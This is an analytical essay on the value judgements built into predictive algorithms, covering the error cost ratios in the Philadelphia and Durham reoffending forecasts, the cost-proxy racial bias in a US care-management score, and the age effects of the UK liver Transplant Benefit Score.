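Suppose that a false alarm costs one unit and a missed case costs R units. A person has a probability p of committing a serious offence. If the department does not flag this person, the expected cost is p × R. If it does, the expected cost is 1 − p, the chance that the flag was unnecessary. Flagging is cheaper when pR is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

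p > 1/(1 + R).

| Cost ratio R | Flag anyone whose risk exceeds | A person at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Not flagged |
| 5 | 16.7% | Not flagged |
| 10 | 9.1% | Flagged |
| 20 | 4.8% | Flagged |

For the person at 15 per cent, flagging has an expected loss of 0.85. Not flagging has an expected loss of 0.75 at R = 5 and 1.5 at R = 10. The forecast is the same in both cases, so the ratio alone determines whether the person sees an officer from a small, intensive unit or one who supervises hundreds of other people.

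A forest that decides by majority vote has, in effect, a threshold of 50 per cent. Berk and colleagues kept the majority vote but set how many people each tree sampled from those who had faced a homicide charge and how many from those who had not. Imagine a hundred people, each with a 15 per cent risk, of whom 15 go on to offend. If the sampling makes offenders ten times as common relative to everyone else, those 15 count as 150 against 85, or 64 per cent, and the trees will tend to vote to flag such people. If it makes them five times as common, they count as 75 against 85, or 47 per cent, and the vote goes the other way, which matches the table.

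In practice the match is rough, so the researchers adjusted the samples by trial and error until false alarms outnumbered missed cases by about ten to one. The ratio therefore affects every tree from the start of training. Nobody could find it by inspecting a branch, but it is easy to see in a count of the model's errors.

### Who chose the ratio

Berk and colleagues report that, in several conversations, department officials described missing a future killer as a very serious error. False alarms troubled the officials much less, since the main cost would be extra services and the people wrongly flagged were likely to commit other serious crimes anyway. When the researchers pushed for a number, the officials broadly agreed that a missed killer was ten times as bad as a false alarm.

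For the broader category of serious offences, the department's leaders also began with a ratio of 10. According to Barnes and Hyatt, the resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could manage. After weeks of studying caseloads and staffing, the leaders had concluded that they could supervise at most about 15 per cent of cases as high risk. After several more attempts, they arrived at a model with about 2.6 false alarms per missed case.

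Barnes and Hyatt describe the 2.6 as the leaders' judgement of how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, but this seems doubtful. The leaders had too few officers to act on their first answer, and nothing suggests that they had come to think of a missed robbery or murder as a quarter as bad as before. As the department found that it could handle more high-risk cases, partly because nearly half of the high-risk group was in jail on any given day, it let the ratio rise again. On the 2001 cases, the three live models produced 1.5, 1.75 and 2.0 false alarms per missed case. Whoever set the department's budget therefore also influenced the ratio, whether or not anyone put the question to them in those terms.

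The ratio also affected which outcome the model was built to predict. If the leaders had chosen a five-year period instead of two, or had counted burglary as serious, more people would have qualified as truly high risk. With a five-year period, high-risk people would have made up more than 15 per cent of all cases, and the department could have stayed within its limit only by accepting more missed cases than false alarms, which the leaders found unacceptable.

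Barnes and Hyatt insist that balancing the errors is "not a job for a statistician", because the agency's leaders have to live with the consequences. In Philadelphia the leaders did choose the balance, so it is unusually easy to say who should explain it. But the researchers had to translate that choice into sample sizes, and the people under supervision also had to live with the consequences.

### HART in Durham

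Barnes later helped to build a similar forest in England. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary developed with statisticians at the University of Cambridge. It classified people the police had arrested as at high, moderate or low risk of offending over the next two years. The police could offer those at moderate risk a place on Checkpoint, an alternative to prosecution that aims to prevent reoffending. HART was trained on data from about 104,000 periods of custody between 2008 and 2012, used 34 inputs and contained over 4.2 million decision points.

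HART's overall accuracy was 62.8 per cent on just under 15,000 custody records from 2013, down from an estimated 68.5 per cent on the data used to build it. Among people who turned out to be high risk, accuracy fell from 72.6 to 52.7 per cent, so HART failed to flag nearly half of the people the police most wanted to identify.

Sheena Urwin, then head of criminal justice at Durham's police force, says in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that the worst error would be forecasting low risk for someone who went on to offend. It is harder to find out how much worse the force considered that error. The executive summary by Oswald and colleagues, who include Urwin and Barnes, gives the model's size, data and accuracy but no cost ratio. Their proposed checklist for police algorithms includes a force's justification for its rates of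 false alarms and missed cases, and for any precautionary approach to missed cases, but not who set the balance between them or what number they chose.

The same ratio would also have had different consequences in Durham. A false alarm in Philadelphia brought closer supervision, whereas a Durham suspect wrongly forecast as high risk could lose the chance to avoid prosecution. But custody officers in Durham could disregard the forecast. They made their own predictions alongside HART's, and the two matched only 55.5 per cent of the time, mostly because officers avoided both extremes and rated 61.4 per cent of suspects as moderate.

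*Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time in the Durham pilot and the officers 52.2 per cent. These similar figures are little help in judging whether HART did what the force wanted, because overall accuracy counts every error equally, while the force considered some errors worse than others.

Durham police used HART on more than 12,000 people between 2016 and 2021, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, and have since stopped using it. Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, lists the deliberate overestimation of risk among HART's flaws. The National Institute of Justice, the US agency that funded the Philadelphia project, describes that project's models in almost the same terms but presents the overestimation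 as a design choice based on the department's goals.

Whether this is overestimation depends on what "high risk" means. The label can be correct for someone with a 15 per cent risk if it means risky enough to justify closer attention, but it is wrong about most people who receive it if it means that they will commit a serious offence. Barnes and Hyatt use the second definition, yet even in the data used to train Model C, 62 per cent of the high-risk cases led to no serious charge within two years.

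### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science were debating this kind of choice long before random forests existed. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. The threshold formula puts Rudner's argument into numbers. The hypothesis is that this person belongs in the high-risk group, and 1/(1 + R) is the probability at which the evidence is strong enough to act on.

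Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. In Philadelphia, managers would then see "15 per cent" instead of "high risk". This is a good suggestion, because the label hides the relative weight given to the two kinds of error, and a percentage would not. But the managers would still need to choose a cut-off, so the value judgement would pass to them.

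Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who settles on a probability is already accepting the hypothesis that this probability is right. Heather Douglas strengthened the point in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) by showing that scientists face the same problem at earlier stages of their work. In one of her examples, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed cancer in a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Calling the doubtful slides cancerous risks overregulation, while calling them healthy risks harm to the public. Scientists make this choice before anyone calculates how dangerous dioxin is.

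The Philadelphia researchers faced a similar choice when they decided what counts as an offence, and they counted charges rather than convictions. Berk and colleagues defend this for homicide on the grounds that prosecutors often have to drop cases when witnesses fail to appear, sometimes after threats. Barnes and Hyatt call it a difficult decision because the department answers to judges, who might prefer to rely on what a court has proved. Counting charges treats some innocent people as offenders, while counting convictions misses some people who did offend. The figure of 15 per cent therefore depends on an earlier judgement about which mistake matters more, and so would the probabilities if the department had reported only those.

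Justin Biddle applies the argument to software that predicts reoffending in "On Predicting Recidivism". He holds that developers make value-laden trade-offs throughout development, from framing the problem and choosing data to deciding how to use the result. A developer therefore cannot defend a ratio by pointing to the data alone, though some ratios may still be better than others.

### Leaving the ratio unset

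An agency uses a cost ratio even if it never discusses one. Berk and colleagues gave the same inputs to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a probability for each person. The resulting model was 99 per cent accurate by the usual measure, but it flagged only two people out of 30,000, one of them wrongly, and missed 321 of the 322 who faced a homicide charge.

Berk and colleagues attribute the regression's weaker results to its assumption of simple relationships between inputs and outcome. In their data the risk falls steeply between the ages of 18 and 30 and then levels off, which such a method handles badly. The cut-off probably contributed too. The regression appears to have used the customary 50 per cent, which is the right threshold only if R = 1. When barely one person in a hundred faces a homicide charge, almost nobody has a 50 per cent risk. The forest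 had a ratio of about 10 built in. With a lower cut-off, the regression would have correctly identified more people but also raised more false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the forest and how much from the ratio.

A default of R = 1 implies that failing to spot a future killer is no worse than supervising a harmless person too closely. Nobody at the department believed this, but an analyst could have put it into effect by leaving the software's default setting unchanged.

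Judging a model by its overall accuracy relies on the same assumption. Model C classified 57.8 per cent of the 2001 cases correctly. Labelling everyone low risk would have been correct in 63.2 per cent of them, so a manager choosing by accuracy would have preferred it, even though it would have missed every serious offender.

An agency may also work down a ranked list until it runs out of staff, without choosing a ratio. The risk of the last person to get a place then implies one. If that risk is 20 per cent, the agency is acting as if R were 4. If the next year's group is higher-risk and the last place goes to someone at 25 per cent, R has fallen to 3 without anyone deciding to change it.

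As with any unnoticed default, an official who could have changed R = 1 owes an explanation for it, even if it would be unfair to blame them.

### What a ratio leaves out

The threshold formula assumes that flagging a dangerous person prevents the offence. If closer supervision prevents only a quarter of the offences that would otherwise occur, flagging someone avoids only a quarter of the expected harm, and the threshold becomes 1/(1 + R/4). At R = 10 this is 28.6 per cent instead of 9.1, and the person at 15 per cent no longer qualifies. Berk and colleagues say that nobody yet knew whether extra services would prevent homicides, and that some of the people the model identified committed new crimes before the department could offer them anything. By 2012 the department had run a randomised trial in which lighter supervision did not increase offending among low-risk people, but its trial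 of how to manage high-risk people was still under way. The leaders therefore had much less evidence for intensifying supervision of high-risk people than for relaxing it for low-risk people.

Officials can also choose a ratio without realising what it commits them to, as the leaders did when they first answered 10 for serious offences and only afterwards discovered how many people it would flag. The homicide model has a less obvious problem. Berk and colleagues checked the ratio by counting errors, and found 9.5 false alarms per missed case, close to the target of 10. But the number of errors doesn't measure how bad each one is. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the department should flag only people whose risk is at least 9.1 per cent. Only 7.2 per cent of the 1,901 people the forest flagged faced a homicide charge.

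If a missed case counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the forecasts' 185 missed cases and 1,764 false alarms total 3,614. Flagging nobody would have meant 322 missed cases, for a total of 3,220. By the officials' own ratio, the department would have done better to ignore the forecasts, even if closer supervision had prevented every killing the model correctly predicted. Flagging these people makes sense only if a missed case is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The officials may well have believed that, given how little false alarms worried them, but in that case their real ratio was higher than 10 to 1.

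Model C passes the same test on its training data, where it produced 1.6 false alarms per correct flag against a stated ratio of 2.6. It fails on the 2001 cases, where it produced 3.8. Barnes and Hyatt caution that these cases may be too old to represent later probationers. Anyone could have calculated these ratios from the published tables without examining the model's decision trees, but the researchers were much better placed than the officials to notice the problem.

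A single error ratio does not determine who bears the errors. Model C forecast high risk for more than a quarter of the cases from one West Philadelphia postcode, compared with 15.7 per cent of cases overall. The ratio would be the same whether the false alarms were spread evenly across the city or concentrated in a few neighbourhoods or one ethnic group. Amsterdam's welfare office later tried to solve this problem with a separate constraint.

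The ratio also does not show whose burdens officials counted when they chose it. Berk and colleagues report that officials thought of a false alarm mainly as money spent on services, and Barnes and Hyatt likewise describe it as an unwarranted use of the agency's resources. For the person under supervision, a false alarm means more appointments, and missing one can lead to prison. If the officials had counted that burden, they might have settled on a lower ratio.

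## A US health-care programme: choosing what to predict

Philadelphia's officials argued about how to weigh errors in predicting serious crime, which was close to what they wanted to prevent. Many American hospitals used software to find the patients who most needed extra care, and it ranked them by how much their treatment was likely to cost. It predicted cost well, but cost was a poor choice of target.

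### The care programme and the software

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals would ideally give them to the patients who would benefit most. That benefit is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the extra care. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and look for software that predicts who those patients are.

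*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such product at a large academic hospital, without naming its manufacturer. The software uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, the product scored 70 million patients a year.

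The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If a score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received information from medical records and insurance claims and was asked to consider enrolling the patient.

### Sicker at the same score

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. About 71 per cent had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. The researchers compared each patient's score with their health in the year the score covered. They measured health mainly by counting active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure.

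At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 such conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. These results matter because doctors might record diagnoses differently for different patients, and blood tests are less open to that problem.

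To see how this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors and administrators also affected who actually enrolled, and 19.2 per cent of enrolled patients were Black. The simulation used data on how ill patients turned out to be, which no software could have had in advance.

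Black patients were sicker on average than White patients, with 1.9 active conditions to 1.2, and so needed a larger share of the places than the software gave them. But they made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those automatically identified, so a manager who compared only these two percentages might have thought that the software favoured them.

According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the findings concern only one algorithm at one medical centre. But the centre was probably not unusual, because the manufacturer later found the same pattern in its own national data. It is less certain that other companies' products had the same fault, but many of them also predicted cost.

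### How an accurate prediction produces an unfair ranking

The software predicted costs reasonably well, and an engineer who checked whether it was equally accurate for Black and White patients would have been satisfied. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The trouble arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and fewer specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that even insured patients might get less care because they live far from a clinic, lack transport or cannot leave a job or a child. Some patients' distrust of doctors, and some doctors' different treatment of Black patients, may also contribute.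 In a trial in Oakland, Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

The fault can arise even when the software makes no errors. Suppose a programme takes everyone who will cost at least $12,000 next year. Suppose also that each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of spending in group A but only $2,400 in group B, because people in group B see doctors less often.

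| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Cost in group B | Who gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9,000 | $7,200 | Nobody |
| 4 | $12,000 | $9,600 | Group A only |
| 5 | $15,000 | $12,000 | Both groups |

Someone in group B needs five conditions to qualify, one more than someone in group A. In general, if a group spends s dollars per condition and the cut-off is T dollars, its members need T/s conditions to qualify, so members of the group that spends less always need more conditions. Two people who cost $12,000 each get the same score, as they should if cost is the target, but the one from group B is sicker. Better predictions of cost would not remove this difference.

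Leaving out race does not solve the problem either, because the software predicts future costs from past costs and procedures, which already reflect how much care a patient managed to get. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case and examines how the choice of inputs, as well as the target, affects which patients a hospital finds. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend that developers draw a diagram of what causes what before they train a model. Here the diagram would place access to care between need and cost, and a developer would have to ask whether ethnicity affects access.

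### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three models on the same hospital's data that differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
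|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. None of these models came near the simulation's 46.5 per cent, so that figure is a poor guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target alone.

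The table also weakens the best defence of predicting total cost, which is that these programmes exist partly to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes prevent sudden deterioration that would put a patient in hospital, but increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost was therefore the most relevant measure for anyone who wanted savings. The model that predicted it identified more avoidable cost than the total-cost model did, as well as more illness and more Black patients. Even the model trained on chronic conditions identified almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model.

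A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. It treats mild and severe conditions alike, and it can miss undiagnosed illness in patients who rarely see a doctor. It also measures need rather than benefit, so a hospital that uses it still assumes that the neediest patients benefit most.

### Vendor, insurer and hospital

The vendor chose to predict total cost, which was understandable because insurance claims record costs reliably and no single number measures health. The rest of the industry did the same. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

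This explains the choice, but the vendor should still have checked it. Researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care than equally sick White patients. The vendor's claims data included diagnoses, and after the study's researchers contacted it, the vendor repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It could presumably have done something similar earlier. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone at the company wanted this result or noticed the risk and ignored it, so negligence is the most likely charge on the scale that Hilbert borrows from criminal law.

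Insurers pay for care, so they have an interest in who will be expensive. The hospital had a reason to think about cost too, because its patients were in "risk-based" contracts, under which a provider typically gains or loses money depending on what its patients cost. *Introducing the Team Card* traces the bias to the definition of the problem, and in particular to whether a programme is supposed to cut costs or widen access to care. If an insurer wanted savings and a hospital wanted to help the sickest, they needed to settle that disagreement before anyone bought software. Obermeyer and colleagues do not report what the insurers asked for or knew, so it is hard to say how much blame the insurers deserve.

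The hospital did not choose the target, but it was very well placed to discover the fault. It had the scores, test results and patients' self-reported race, and the main finding came from comparing them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a newer method could identify the least biased of the three targets from only 1,024 patient records. The method's developers had the advantage of already knowing what was wrong, but a hospital with tens of thousands of patients could not plausibly say it had too little data.

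The hospital could also have reduced the harm without changing the product. In another simulation, the researchers kept the software's scores and the number of patients enrolled at each score level, but filled those places with the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions. This raised the share of Black patients in the programme to 26.9 per cent. The doctors' actual choices produced a share of 19.2 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients had been chosen at random at each score level, and that difference could easily be chance. The doctors had some control over enrolment, but they may not have known that a Black patient with a moderate score could be seriously ill.

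Many people were involved, and both the vendor and the hospital could say that they relied on someone else. The vendor followed industry practice, and the hospital trusted a product presented as a predictor of need. But each had enough data to test whether that trust was justified. The vendor owes an explanation for predicting cost, and the hospital owes a separate one for using the score to allocate care without checking it against health.

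### What the vendor and regulators did next

The vendor confirmed the problem in its national data, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, using the same inputs and training process. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the study appeared, they planned to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

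In 2020 Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the use of race and ethnicity in health algorithms, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. In April 2021 the Federal Trade Commission warned that selling or using racially biased algorithms breaks consumer protection law, as the privacy group EPIC reported in *FTC: Racially Biased AI Violates FTC Act*. The warning was a blog post addressed to companies in general and did not penalise this vendor.

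In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created a more specific duty by issuing a rule that applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to "patient care decision support tools". Section 1557 bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the tools include software and paper flowcharts if they support clinical decisions. Covered organisations must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use such tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. The duty therefore applies to a hospital that receives federal money, but may not apply to a vendor that doesn't.

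In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the rest of the rule, including this part, remains in force, as an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms. However, HHS has since weakened a related protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that a new HHS rule no longer counts *disparate impact* as a way to establish such discrimination. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. The cost score is a clear example, since the software did not use race and nobody seems to have meant to disadvantage Black patients. It is uncertain how far HHS will now enforce the 2024 duty in such cases.

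Hospitals will also find it harder to check the predictive tools they buy. From 28 December 2026, HHS will no longer require vendors of certified health software to provide standard information about how they designed and tested these tools. The American Hospital Association had asked HHS to keep this requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts, though a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get it.

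### Publishing the design of an opaque system

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that an institution can justify using an opaque model without explaining its inner workings. The institution must publish the goal, how the goal was made measurable, how well the system performs, and proof that it applies the system consistently. They call this *design publicity*. Their example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. If the vendor publishes that it treats admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, security experts can object to that weighting without knowing how the software recognises faces.

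Loi and colleagues also argue that such a system can justify individual decisions that turn out to be mistaken. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions that officials administer impartially. Similarly, they say, if a model serves justified goals to a justified degree and applies the same rules to everyone, its decisions are just even though some of its predictions are wrong.

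Loi and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in June 2019, four months before the study of the care programme appeared, so they did not design their proposal around it. The table shows roughly what the four requirements would have produced.

| Requirement | What the public would have learned |
|---|---|
| Goal | The software finds patients with complex health needs |
| Translation into a measurable objective | It predicts total medical spending next year |
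| Performance | Its predictions of spending are about equally accurate for Black and White patients |
| Consistency | The same model scores every patient |

The fault is in the second row, where anyone who knew about unequal access to care could have spotted it, although the goal looks reasonable and the last two answers look reassuring. The researchers compared scores with health and then changed the target, without having to trace how the software reached any particular score. A simple, readable model that predicted cost equally well would have had much the same fault, so the model's complexity does not explain why sick patients missed out. Commercial secrecy is a likelier reason that nobody outside the industry found the fault sooner.

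The case also shows that the performance requirement has to include an independent measure of the goal, such as how ill the selected patients are, broken down by group. A vendor that reports only how well it predicts its target will not reveal that the target is wrong. Loi and colleagues require vendors to justify their choice of measure, but a vendor that sincerely believed cost was the right measure could have offered a justification that its whole industry accepted.

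For the same reason, publication may not be enough. The Society of Actuaries' comparison had already shown that the industry judged these products by how well they predicted cost, but this did not lead the vendor to change its target. Loi and colleagues would reply that design publicity is meant to make criticism possible and cannot guarantee it. That seems fair, but it means a hospital cannot defend a target merely by saying that it was public and nobody complained.

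### Outside checks and the refused patient

Without patients' health records, a critic could have argued that using cost as a proxy might disadvantage Black patients, but could not have shown that they had, on average, one more chronic condition than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues had those records, along with the patients' later spending and the software's inputs, scores and objective. They call this a rare opportunity, because companies usually keep such products secret and researchers have to guess how a disparity arises. The hospital could not publish the records because they contained private medical information, so the researchers released an artificial dataset instead. Design publicity therefore works much better if an independent auditor can see the confidential data.

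Another objection is that a patient who does not get a place may want an explanation of their own case. Loi and colleagues deliberately leave this aside and ask what would justify a system from an impartial point of view. They point out that explanations of single decisions also have limits. A hospital could truthfully tell a patient that they would have got a place if their care had cost $4,000 more. This might make the patient suspicious, but it would not explain why cost should matter or show that the rule disadvantaged Black patients in general.

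They also consider someone who accepts the system as a whole but asks for an exception. They answer that the hospital would fail to treat people equally if it made an exception for an arbitrary reason, such as who the patient's father is. If it made one for everybody who wanted it, the system could no longer achieve the goal that justified it.

This is a good answer to a patient who simply wants a place, but not to one whose claims are missing a diagnosis, because that patient is asking the hospital to apply its rule to the right facts. It also fails for the Black patients who missed out because of the cost score. The argument from Rawls defends mistaken decisions only when the design is justified, and this design wasn't. Once the hospital knew that, it had good reason to look again at the patients just below the cut-off, even if none of them had complained.

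## Liver transplants in the UK: choosing how far ahead to count benefit

The software in the American care programme predicted spending, although the hospitals cared about illness. The UK's scheme for allocating donated livers comes much closer to its goal, because it predicts how long patients will live with and without a transplant. But it counts only the next five years, and a successful transplant can add decades to a young adult's life. The committee that approved this limit heard in advance that it would disadvantage younger patients.

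### How a patient gets an offer

On 1 April 2023, 815 people were waiting for a liver in the UK, and 1,148 more joined the list over the next year. Only 884 received a liver in that time, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026).

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that organises organ donation, used to offer most livers to the nearest transplant centre first and then to others in turn. Doctors at the centre usually chose the sickest suitable patient. On 20 March 2018 NHSBT introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. For each liver, a computer now ranks suitable adults across the country by their Transplant Benefit Score, and NHSBT offers the liver to the person at the top. If that patient's surgeon declines, NHSBT offers it to the next person on the list.

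NHSBT does not use the score for every liver. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to centres, which choose the recipient. Livers from brain-dead donors go first to patients who will die within days without a transplant, and those that surgeons can divide go first to children and small adults. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports that NHSBT used the score to offer 68 per cent of livers from brain-dead donors in the scheme's first two years.

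The scheme also has a separate list, ordered by waiting time, for patients with certain rare conditions. A computer selects at random whether a liver goes to that list or to the main one. At launch, the rare-conditions list had a 3 per cent chance of being selected. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets the chance at 10 per cent, based on the share of new patients who have these conditions.

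### Two survival curves

A survival curve shows what share of similar patients are still alive at each moment. The area under the curve up to five years is the average time such patients live within those five years. If half of them died at once and the rest lived throughout, the area would be two and a half years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for transplant staff, defines the score as the area between two such curves:

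score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years on the waiting list.

Nobody can score more than about 1,826, the number of days in five years. The first term depends on the donor as well as the patient, so the order of patients can change from one liver to the next.

Both predictions come from Cox regression, a standard method in medical statistics. The statisticians start with a baseline survival curve for a typical patient, a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who is living at home. They then estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk of death, and combine these effects into a single multiplier, r. If a share S of baseline patients survive to a given date, the model predicts that a share S to the power r of patients with multiplier r will too. For example, if 80 per cent of baseline patients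 survive a year, a patient with a multiplier of 2 has a predicted 64 per cent chance of doing so, because 0.8² = 0.64.

NHSBT fitted four models, a waiting-list model and a post-transplant model for patients with liver cancer and another pair for patients without it. The original waiting-list models used data on 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and the post-transplant models used data on 3,484 transplants from the same years. At launch the score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The 2025 policy lists 16 about the patient and six about the donor, including the patient's age, blood tests, type of liver disease and number of tumours, and the donor's age and cause of death.

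These models are much simpler than the forests used in Philadelphia and Durham. A statistician who has the coefficients can calculate any score in a spreadsheet. But the coefficients are hard to interpret one at a time, because some effects depend on others. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper for the scheme's committee, warns against interpreting such effects separately. To see how age affects the score, a statistician has to calculate scores for many patients and compare them.

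Patients found the scheme far more opaque than statisticians did. In 2018 the patient charity PSC Support told people on the list to expect a letter about the new system, in *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced*. But Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, discovered the score's existence by accident. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues retell her story, from a *Financial Times* investigation of November 2023, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Her liver doctors knew little about the score, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and worked out the effect of age by trying different values, without needing to understand Cox regression.

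### What the committee compared

The Liver Advisory Group, a committee of NHSBT, set up a working group on allocation in 2007. In 2013 it asked a new group to find the allocation system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. The same system may not be best at both.

The group simulated four rules on the 1,287 patients and 629 donors of 2013. A rule based on *need* gives the liver to whoever would die soonest without it. A rule based on *utility* gives it to whoever would live longest with it, and one based on *benefit* gives it to whoever would gain the most survival time from it.

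| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Total patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing arrangements | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Benefit came out best, and the group recommended it in November 2014. The Liver Advisory Group approved it in principle in May 2015, after a consultation that included patient groups.

The table shows that the second survival curve added little. Ranking by need alone would have produced 606 of the 681 extra patient-years, or 89 per cent, and prevented just as many deaths. The totals appear to stop at five years, since they average about four years per patient and the waiting-list model does not follow patients for longer than five. If so, the committee tested the five-year score with a simulation that could not have shown how much benefit was lost by ignoring survival after five years.

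### Fewer deaths, and longer waits for the young

Allen and colleagues, several of whom designed the scheme, compared national records from before and after its launch. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and patients lived significantly longer after joining the list. Survival after a transplant did not get worse. According to NHSBT's own figures, 61 of 1,194 patients (about 5 per cent) died or became too ill for a transplant in the scheme's first full year, compared with 7 per cent in 2013. The simulation had predicted 4 per cent.

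This is good evidence that the new arrangements save lives, but weaker evidence that the score does. NHSBT introduced the score and replaced regional offers with a national list at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list, or a better measure of need, explains the improvement.

Younger adults now wait 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Before 2018, the gap was about 40 days for people aged 26 to 39, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. The "four times" in the BBC headline therefore probably refers to how much the gap has grown rather than to the wait itself.

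In 2024 researchers published scores for 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease, all ill enough to qualify for a transplant. They calculated the scores using assessments at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, together with some synthetic data. The table gives the median score for each age group.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
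| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill on the standard scale, yet the older patients scored nearly twice as high under the UK formula. Many younger patients needed a severity above 60 before an offer became likely. For some older patients, an offer could become likely at a severity below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. The corresponding American and continental European formulas did not favour either age group.

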